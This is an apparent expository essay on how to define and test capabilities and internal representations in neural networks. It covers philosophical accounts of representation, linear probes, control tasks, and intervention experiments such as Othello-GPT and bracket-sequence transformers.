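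According to Ludușan, Cath replies that Louis knows how to find the digit in circumstances where he has far greater computing power, but not with his actual powers. This reply treats computing power like the pianist's arms. But there must be a limit on what we add, because with enough added to his mind, Louis could do anything. The cyclist's case suggests that we may restore a leg or give Louis more time and memory, but may not give either of them a skill he has not learned.

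### What counts as a model's trying

A person may fail a test because she did not try. To apply Hawley's idea to a language model, we need to say what trying would mean for a model. Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that does not require the model to be an agent. In their sense, a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model has the capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

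They identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. They treat the prompt as a background condition, along with the sampling method, which uses the model's scores for the possible next tokens to pick each one. So when a better prompt merely brings out a capability, they can say the model had it all along. A filter that blocks every harmful answer would likewise leave the model's general capability intact, though the model and filter together would lack it.

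They also propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that does not. Suppose a model answers 57 when we ask for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, replacing 23 with 24 does not change the answer, so the model has answered correctly without trying to add.

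Harding and Sharadin measure a capability by discarding outputs that are not attempts and calculating the success rate for the rest. This keeps refusals from counting as failures, but it can make a narrow capability look broad. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 questions and answers 95 of the other 100 correctly. It succeeds on 95% of its attempts but on only 9.5% of the questions. If it refuses the difficult questions, the 95% figure does not show how well it would answer them. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

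An evaluator can also supply the answer herself through prompts and sampling. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule that turns a question into an input. One such rule would add the two numbers and tell the model to print the result, so the prompt for 23 + 34 would be "Print 57" and the prompt for 24 + 34 would be "Print 58". The output would change with the numbers and stay the same if "print" were changed to "write", so the model could pass a careless version of their test. We would have to put a wrong sum in the prompt to find out that the model was only copying.

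Repeated sampling can have the same effect. A program that answers a yes-or-no question at random has a 99.9% chance, or 1 − (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, of giving the right answer at least once in ten tries. But the program can't tell which answer is right, so someone who knows how to answer the question has to pick it out.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. It changes the network's parameters, so by Harding and Sharadin's criterion a fine-tuned model is a different model. Counting its success as success by the original would be a mistake, like saying that a beginner knows how to swim because she could swim after lessons. A network with random parameters can also learn many tasks through training, so by the same reasoning it would have all those abilities before any training.

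*The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require training. But the method alone does not show whether a capability was latent. Steering can supply the answer if an operator chooses a new direction for each question, and a little fine-tuning may only stop a model from refusing. If we fine-tune a model to answer history questions and it then answers chemistry questions it used to refuse, it probably already had the chemistry knowledge, because the training contained none. It is safer to ask what information the prompt, steering or training provided than whether the parameters changed.

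### Two models that score 95%

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and both score 95%. The rule model uses a correct rule to work out each answer, but a random error reverses its output 5% of the time. The cue model ignores the question and copies a cue, such as a mark in the corner of the page, that matches the right answer 95% of the time.

If the cue no longer depends on the right answer, the rule model does as well as before, but the cue model is right only half the time, when the cue happens to match the answer.

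| Circumstances | Rule model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the answer 95% of the time | 95% | 95% |
| Cue is independent of the answer | 95% | 50% |
| Cue agrees with the answer 5% of the time | 95% | 5% |

The result again depends on the choice of circumstances. If a share s of the test questions have an independent cue and the rest have the original one, the cue model scores 0.95 − 0.45s. With a threshold of 0.9, it passes if s is at most 1/9. An evaluator who included only a few altered questions might see a small drop in the score and conclude that the model was fairly robust.

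*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) discusses a formula from educational testing that shows why the original score cannot separate the models. A test-taker who has all the skills a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is now the chance of a slip. For a test-taker missing at least one of those skills, the probability is g, the chance of a successful guess. The rule model has the skill and scores 95% because s = 0.05, while the cue model gets the same score without the skill because g = 0.95. Without separate evidence about g, a score of 95% is consistent with either model.

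Asking the same question repeatedly provides some evidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success on each question, with a threshold to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. The rule model has a 95% chance of success on every question. If its errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be right 99.3% of the time. The cue model is always right on 95% of the questions and always wrong on the others, so taking the majority leaves its accuracy at 95%. But a model with a good rule and a few fixed gaps would show the same pattern, so we have to vary the cue to find out whether the model relies on it.

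Harding and Sharadin describe a real case of this kind. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that three rules of thumb could largely explain its success. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

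### Changing the circumstances or changing the state

These experiments change only the network's circumstances, whereas another kind changes only a state inside the network. Both show what would happen if something were different, so they are easy to confuse.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, describes experiments of the first kind in terms of causal intervention. It measures a model's success at a task when the prompt contains correct results for the steps the task depends on, wrong results, or no results. If correct results help, the model may have had trouble with the earlier steps. But the intervention changes the model's input rather than a state inside the model, so it does not show which state normally carries the results.

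The four-unit network shows why changing the circumstances cannot settle that question. h1 and the idle unit h3 have the same value on every possible input, so no change to the inputs can separate them. To tell them apart, one has to change h1 while leaving the input and h3 alone.

A test of success applies to the whole network. If the network passes, something in it must respond to the right features of its inputs, but that could be one state or many working together. If the network fails, a state inside it may still be correct. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses two corresponding ways to define a capability. Under the first, a model can add if its outputs match correct addition over a stated set of inputs. Under the second, it can add if it contains any circuit (a group of connected units) that can perform addition, whether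 or not the circuit is active. A model whose adding circuit never affected its output could add only in the second sense.

Changing a state also doesn't show how a network would perform in other circumstances. Suppose the cue model stores its cue in a single unit, and replacing that unit's value with the value from an input with the opposite cue reverses the answer every time. This is strong evidence that the unit produces the output, and on the original questions its value matches the right answer 95% of the time. But the model's accuracy still falls to 50% when the cue becomes independent of the right answer. Its wrong answers could come from a unit that misrepresents the right answer or from one that correctly represents the cue, depending on what the unit represents.

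## When an internal state represents something

Something that has a meaning can cause an effect without its meaning making any difference to that effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if the word had meant something else, or nothing.

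The unit that stores the cue in the cue model causes the output, but what it represents may play no part in this, just as the meaning of the soprano's word plays no part in breaking the glass. The unit may just hold a number that a later step multiplies.

### Triggers and wiring

Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a switch and turns on the heating. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heating came on when it did. The structuring cause explains why the bending strip turns on the heating rather than the lights. An electrician connected the strip to the heating, and she chose the strip because the way it bends depends on the temperature.

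In animals, learning can connect an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a tone is sounding. A brain state that occurs when the tone sounds comes to cause pressing because it indicates the tone. From then on, Dretske held, the state has the function of indicating the tone. If it occurs in silence, it misrepresents the tone as sounding, and the rat presses without getting food. Only the state's physical properties trigger the pressing, but what it indicates explains why it triggers pressing and not some other movement.

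Training could play the same part in a neural network. If training had produced the four-unit network, it would have connected h1 to the output because h1 agreed with a on the training examples. This correlation explains why training connected h1 rather than h2, which agreed with a only 90% of the time, but not why it connected h1 rather than the idle copy h3, which agreed with a as often as h1 did.

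Dretske's view makes representation depend on history. Suppose someone picks a network's weights at random and happens to get exactly those of a trained network. The two networks would behave identically on every input and under every intervention, but on Dretske's view only the trained one would have states whose function is to indicate something. Those who find this hard to accept have a reason to define representation by what a state does now.

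### What a representation is for

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge to all such definitions. Anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to say how its role in the system makes it one.

A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round. The pin responds reliably to one thing and causes another, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey argued that many of the states scientists call representations do no more than this. He later complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind" (quoted in Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models*).

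Ramsey thought that maps and models meet the challenge. A traveller can use a map in place of the terrain because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places. By this standard, h1 looks more like a firing pin than a map, since it takes on the value of a and passes it to the output. A network that kept a model of a game board and used it to choose each move would be a better candidate for representing something.

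Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is broader. It starts from a system's task functions. These are outcomes that the system produces robustly, in varied conditions, and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised because of their consequences. A state represents a condition in the world if the system exploits a relation between the two to perform its task functions. The relation can be a match in structure, as with a map, but it can also be a simple correlation.

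One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that keeps reaching a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put in its way. A description of its muscles and nerves would differ for every route. If we say the squirrel represents the feeder's location, we can explain all its successes the same way.

If training had stabilised the four-unit network's tendency to output a, Shea's account would count h1 as representing a, because the network succeeds by exploiting the correlation between them. It would not count h2 or h3, because the network does not exploit their correlations with a.

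### Harding's conditions

Whether a state meets such conditions in a real network is something researchers have to test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations h to represent a property Z when a system performs a task D:

1. Information: h carries information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
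3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h to misrepresent Z on some input.

The usual measure for the first condition is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z, or how surprising its value is on average, and H(Z | h) is the average surprise that remains once we know h. In the four-unit network, a is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so H(a) is 1 bit. Knowing h2 leaves a 10% chance of error, and the remaining surprise is −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The difference is the 0.53 bits that h2 carries about a.

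Researchers cannot calculate these quantities directly in a large network, so they train probes instead. But a powerful probe might compute the property from information that the network could not use in that form. Harding therefore recommends using the smallest probes that succeed.

Testing the other two conditions requires interventions. A simple test for use is to remove the information about Z from h and see whether the system gets worse at D. To test for misrepresentation, we change h so that the probe reads a false value of Z. If the output changes to the one that would be correct if that value were true, the system is treating h as standing for Z.

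| Unit | Carries information about a | Removing it worsens the answers | Flipping the sign gives the answer for the opposite input | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes, 1 bit | yes | yes | yes |
| h2 (correlated) | yes, 0.53 bits | no | no | no |
| h3 (idle copy) | yes, 1 bit | no | no | no |
| g (always on) | no | nothing to remove | yes | no |

The result for g shows why we need all three conditions. A researcher who looked only at the sign flip would conclude that g represents a, but the first condition rules this out.

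h2 differs from a on one input in ten, and it is tempting to call those cases errors. But h2 always equals b, so it is wrong on those inputs only if it represents a in the first place. Nothing in the network treats it as standing for either number.

The conditions are less helpful for deciding how much of a network to include. If we test all four units as one pattern, the pattern passes because it contains h1. The idle copy would then be part of something that represents a, although it contributes nothing. A researcher has to test smaller parts separately to find the one that matters.

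### The mark or the right answer

A single state can carry information about several things. Harding addresses this with a control condition, which says that an intervention on Z should leave probes for any other property Y working about as well as before. For example, to test whether a language model uses a noun's grammatical number, we should change the state's information about number without changing what a probe reads about the noun's gender.

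This doesn't help with the cue model. The unit that stores the cue carries one bit of information about the mark. It also carries about 0.71 bits about the right answer, because the mark matches the right answer 95% of the time. Any change to the unit's value changes what it indicates about both.

On Shea's account, the unit would represent the right answer rather than the mark. The unit's correlation with the mark helps the model only because the mark usually goes with the right answer, so the correlation with the right answer explains the model's success more directly. The unit would then misrepresent the right answer whenever the mark went with a wrong one. But someone who wanted to predict what the model would do after the marks changed would do better to say that the unit represents the mark.

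Biologists and philosophers have faced the same problem with frogs. As Baker and colleagues note, cells in part of a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and help it catch prey. Decades of research have not settled whether those cells represent food or small moving objects. Stimulating the cells to make the frog snap when no worm is there shows that they affect its behaviour. It doesn't settle what they represent, because we would expect the frog to snap in either case.

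### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding and Shea both hold that a system succeeds because it represents things correctly and fails because it misrepresents them. Yetman rejects this link, and with it Harding's third condition. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but it is still a map. A driver whose map is right about the highways and wrong about every other road will do as well as a driver with a perfect map if he drives only on highways.

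These examples show that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. The four-unit network is a case of the first, because damage to its last step would make every answer wrong even though h1 still equalled a. But the examples don't refute Harding's condition, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Both maps meet this condition, and the second contains many errors.

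Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. This is a better counterexample, but a defender of Harding can reply that the belief involved could have been false, and then it would not have been knowledge.

He proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Harding's conditions, these do not refer to one particular task. A map of Toronto, for example, helps to explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, not only from the station to a shopping centre.

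### From representation to belief

A state can represent something without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting a state of a language model as a belief. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A state can meet the standards to a greater or lesser degree.

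The first is accuracy. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the tag should usually be right, because we attribute beliefs to the model partly to explain its success. But other properties can match truth on the chosen questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect true sentences. When they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

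The second standard is coherence. If the tag marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also be consistent across combinations of sentences. We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the tag should not mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because a tag that tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also be coherent.

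The third is uniformity: the same method of reading the tag should work for cities, numbers and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for every subject. It would then have beliefs in a sense, but we would have no systematic way to find them. So when one method doesn't work across subjects, the model may lack beliefs, or our methods may be too limited to find them.

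The last condition is that the model uses the internal state. Suppose we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. We then alter its internal state so that the tag marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, we have evidence that it was using the tag.

Testing whether a model uses an internal state is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a noun from plural to singular inside the model, we know that "are" should become "is". But a belief's effect on behaviour also depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs, but would use them differently.

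Herrmann and Levinstein don't need Harding's third condition, because any tag for truth can mark a false sentence as true. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's. A single unit such as h1 represents a but has no value for "a is +1 and b is −1", so it falls far short of belief.

### One cause behind many answers

A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" will usually complete "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" the same way. It may have learned one fact that produces both answers, or memorised each sentence separately.

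Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, tells these cases apart using the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge, which lies between merely behaving as a rule describes and having the rule written down inside. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the outputs that fit the rule have a common cause within the system, a property Davies called causal systematicity.

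Intervening on a network can show whether its answers depend on one internal component or were memorised separately. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to ten questions about the Eiffel Tower. If all ten answers depend on one component, changing it to "Rome" will change them all. If the network has memorised ten separate pairs of question and answer, changing one pair will leave the other nine unchanged. This also answers an objection from W. V. Quine, who asked how we could tell which of several rules guides someone's speech if all the rules describe it equally well. We can intervene, because two systems that behave alike may still respond differently to the same intervention.

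Davies doubted that typical neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought such knowledge requires inputs with similar meanings to share some property that sends them to the same component. In these networks, the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property.

Budding replies that in a language model it is enough for the patterns to be close together. This seems too weak by itself, because two nearby patterns could still go through separate memorised routes. She also cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) edited one fact in a language model and found that its answers to reworded questions usually changed too. That is better evidence, but she notes that edits in other places worked about as well, so it is unclear where the common cause is.

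A common cause need not represent anything. Budding, following Davies, does not require that we can say what it stands for. In the four-unit network, both h1 and g are causes of every correct answer. So if we treat reporting a as a single pattern, searching for a common cause does not distinguish the unit that represents a from the one that keeps the network running. To tell them apart, we also have to ask what information each carries.

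### Language models and look-up tables

Sceptics have argued that language models need no representations, because they only retrieve stored text. A multiplication table, similarly, contains only stored answers, so it gives the right answer for any pair of numbers up to 12 × 12 but has no answer for 13 × 12.

Yetman uses two experiments to argue against this view. In the first, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. They then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, and tested it on games of every kind. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, although it could not have stored the missing games.

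In the second, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples of colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then shifted all the pairings together, so that every pair was new but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, which a stored list of pairs could not explain.

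Yetman argues that an approximate table, which a sceptic may appeal to, is not an alternative to representation. He imagines a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. Given "kitty", which is new to it, the program returns the French for "kitten", because both words contain "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman argues that such a program already represents features of words.

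That is true, but the kind of feature matters. "Kitchen" also shares the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten", so the program would translate it as "kitten" too. The program represents spelling at most. The sceptic's real complaint may be that language models represent features of text and not of the world. Yetman leaves that question open.

Yetman also accepts that behaviour alone can't prove his case. A mother who reaches her children's school by a new route may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Researchers tested Othello-GPT more directly by changing its internal record of one square, and its moves then fitted the altered board. Together with the missing games, this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. It doesn't show that every fluent answer from a language model depends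 on a representation, and Yetman doesn't claim this.

### Is the content only a gloss?

The most general objection to all these accounts is that the physical state alone produces the behaviour, whatever it represents. Suppose a greenhouse has two copies of the four-unit network. In one, a comes from a thermometer and is +1 when the air is warm. In the other, a comes from a soil sensor and is +1 when the soil is wet. We say that h1 represents warmth in the first copy and moisture in the second, yet both networks carry out the same steps on the same numbers. What h1 represents therefore seems to be something we add for our own purposes, which the philosopher Frances Egan calls a "gloss".

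Dretske would reply that the content explains how the networks developed. If training produced both copies, it connected h1 to the output in one because h1 correlated with warmth, and in the other because it correlated with moisture. Content therefore helps explain why the connection formed, but once training is over, the connection would work the same way even if h1 no longer correlated with anything. Dretske thought this was enough because he took behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, so explaining behaviour means explaining why that state causes that movement.

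Shea replies that the numbers inside the first copy explain why it now outputs +1 but not why +1 is correct, because that depends on whether the air is warm. To explain the network's success, we have to mention how h1 is related to the air. This seems right, and it doesn't require the content to cause anything.

For a network this simple, it is hard to deny that the word "represents" adds nothing once we have said that h1 correlates with warmth and controls the output. Ramsey's comparison with the firing pin would lead us to expect this. The word is more useful when a system combines many such states and uses them for different purposes, as Othello-GPT seems to do with its states for the squares of the board.

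Yetman accepts the objector's main premise, writing that information "plays no causal role" and that only physical states have effects. But if a state represents something, changing it should change the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what it represents. If we know that a state represents a white piece on a particular square, we can predict which moves will become legal if we alter that state. This would be harder to predict from a list of activations.

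Baker and colleagues describe a similar contrast in frogs. A stroke might disrupt a frog's hunting, and so might a precise stimulation that makes it snap at an imaginary worm. Both act through the brain, but only the stimulation produces behaviour that would suit a real worm.

So the objection is right that content has no causal power beyond that of the physical state, but tests can still rule out some interpretations of that state. The claim that g represents a, for example, fails because nothing changes when we swap in g's value from an opposite input. Some choices between interpretations remain open even after every such test, as with the mark and the right answer in the cue model, and in those cases our interests help decide what we say the state represents.

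### Usable information that is never used

The accounts differ most over states like h3, which hold information that the network could easily read but never does. Baker and colleagues group the features of representation into three levels. The first requires only that a state carry information, so at this level a person's heart rate represents her excitement. The second adds relevance or a usable format, and the third adds actual use.

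h3 represents a by the first two standards but not by the third. It also fails Harding's and Shea's conditions. Dretske's account excludes it too, because h3 never acquired a function.

Yetman's position is less clear. He presents his four conditions as enough for representation but does not say that they are necessary, so h3 could fail to meet them and still represent a. Yet he uses them to exclude cases. For example, he says that a map doesn't represent the ink available where it was printed, even though it carries information about that ink, because the map's owner does nothing that depends on this information. By the same reasoning, h3 would not represent a.

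He also infers from a simple probe's success that the network can use the information, just as an adult can surely follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can follow. But this assumes that the network has access to the values the probe reads. In the four-unit network, no later step receives the value of h3, so the network can't use it.

Unused information can still matter. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound. The phrase doesn't affect how she replies to speakers of the language, but she may understand it and act on it once she has learned more. Likewise, an engineer who plans to train a network further for a new task will want to know what information it already contains. The second level is the right one for these purposes.

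Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference how they thought about representation and how they used the word in print. Some thought of representation at a higher level than they used in print, and none used a higher level in print. The poll was small and informal, but it fits Baker and colleagues' observation that many researchers assume a system uses information when they have measured only whether that information can be decoded.

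Explaining why a network gave its answer requires the third level, because unused states like h3 are not part of the explanation.

Whether h3 represents a depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose an engineer connects an alarm to h3, and the alarm stops the network whenever the network's output differs from h3. The network is unchanged, and h3 still has no effect on the answer it computes. But the network and the alarm together now use h3 to decide which answers to let through, so h3 represents a for the larger system.

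## What can be read from a network and what it shows

The easiest condition to test is whether a state carries information at all, and researchers usually test it with a linear probe. Probes take little compute to train and often score above 95%, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems of what the network has computed and what it uses.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's state at layer 20 carries information about whether a statement is true. We would:

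1. collect 2,000 statements and label each one true or false;
2. run the model on each statement and record its state at the last token;
3. set aside 400 of the states for testing;
4. train the probe on the other 1,600;
5. count how many of the 400 test states the probe labels correctly.

The probe consists of a weight for each unit, written w, and a constant b. From a state h it calculates the probability that the statement is true:

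p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. For the state (2, 1), the weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the exponent is −(2 − 1) = −1 and p is about 0.73. The penalty for each statement is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Here it is 0.31 if the statement is true and 1.31 if it is false. Training adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Nothing in the language model changes.

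A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of each label, because a probe that always answers "true" scores 90% if 90% of the statements are true. Many researchers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If the property is a quantity, such as a year of birth, the probe's prediction is w·h + b itself, and training reduces the average squared error.

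### Why high accuracy is cheap

A photograph of a printed page contains the information needed to count the vowels on it, although the camera never counted them. If a program counted the vowels from the photograph, we would learn what the program can do.

A probe can also compute something that the network itself does not. Suppose two units in a layer hold independent numbers x and y, each +1 or −1, and we want to read whether they are equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, but a probe with a hidden layer can get all four right even if the network never compares x with y.

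Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that if a layer keeps all the information in the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that language models do keep all this information. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same states in BERT, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the states. The states then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does, whether or not BERT has learned any grammar.

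### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

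| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have memorised nearly everything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word.

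Pimentel and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind this remedy. They argued that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains, however complex the probe is. They proposed subtracting from this estimate the information that the word alone provides about its part of speech. By this measure, BERT's states added information in only five of the eleven languages they tested. But for explaining behaviour, how easily information can be extracted from a state matters more than how much the state contains, because the later layers of a network can do only a limited amount of computing.

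Random labels are also an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although another test had suggested that it was the most selective probe compared. A state that identifies the word helps a probe learn any fixed label for that word, so success on random labels is partly due to the state. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to extract the labels. Its probes did not need the careful tuning that Hewitt and Liang's needed to become selective.

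Later researchers have also designed controls for the shortcut they suspect a probe of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting where a state came from. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

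None of these controls can distinguish h1 from the idle copy h3 in the four-unit network, so researchers still have to intervene to find out whether a network uses a state. If the intervention changes nothing, the network may not be using the information. But it may also be that the probe's direction was poor, the intervention was too weak, or other parts of the network hold the same information.

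### Directions that decode well and do nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how training can lead a probe to a poor direction. They studied probes for quantities. If we describe the states by directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the weight that the probe gives to each direction is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is the variance of the states along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is 0, and a direction along which the states hardly vary can get a huge weight.

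Suppose the target has variance 1, and the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.8 with the target. A second direction, which the network doesn't use, has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 with the target. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.8 and 10, so it points about 85° away from the direction the network uses. Including the second direction raises the share of variance the probe explains only from 64% to 65%. But swapping two inputs' positions along the probe's direction moves the state along the direction the network uses by less than 1% of the difference between the inputs, so the network's output will hardly change. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.01, and the probe points within 1° of the direction the network uses.

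Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They took the model's state for one person, replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. For comparison, they trained a third direction on the results of such swaps.

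| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error is 13.7 without any intervention, so the most accurate probe had no effect, although the model does contain a direction that affects its answer. This probe's reading error rose to 0.38 on new prompts, so a careful researcher would have had reason to doubt it. In a small transformer trained on a simple random process, however, the probe without a penalty stayed about ten times more accurate on new data than the probe with one, and steering with it still did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its effect in interventions, so a researcher who runs no interventions cannot copy their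 method. They also studied only one language model, and their probes predict a quantity, whereas most probes classify.

Classifying probes can be similarly arbitrary. When Tiwari and colleagues trained probes for truth on Gemma-2-9B, training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the regularisation penalty. But the probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about four of their thirty most important components.

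### Brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with twenty or more kinds of bracket. Everything a network might need to track in this task has an exact definition. To close a bracket correctly, it has to track the most recent bracket that is still open, which programmers call the top of the stack. Two other quantities describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so in the string ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

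The basic networks closed brackets correctly at least 98% of the time when the matching bracket was ten or more places back. A probe on the final state predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with a correlation of 0.35. Sharma and colleagues read the top of the stack from the network's attention, the step in which a token collects information from earlier tokens. In the second layer, over 98% of each closing bracket's attention was on the bracket it had to match.

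They then cut the attention link to the matching bracket in harder versions of the task, which lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Cutting a random link lowered it by about 1. Removing the probe's directions for depth from the final state had no effect. Removing the two main directions for distance also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour depends far more on attention to the top of the stack than on the decoded depth and distance.

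Cutting a link is different from removing a direction, but removing the probe's direction for the top of the stack from the state also had little effect. Yet the last step of the network receives only the final state, so the information about which bracket to close must pass through that state. Removing a probe's direction can therefore miss information that the network uses.

The removal may also have come too late, because the final state arises after the second layer's attention has found the matching bracket. Depth or distance could already have helped to find it. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the probes' directions from the numbers that determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, which suggests that some of the decoded information does help to direct it. But they describe no comparison with random directions for this test, and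 removing random directions did great damage elsewhere.

There is strong evidence that the network uses the attention link, but only weak evidence that it doesn't use depth or distance. The distance probe's correlation was 0.35, so it found only part of the distance information. The probe may have picked up directions along which the states hardly vary, as in Llama-2-7B, which would explain why removing them did less harm than removing random ones.

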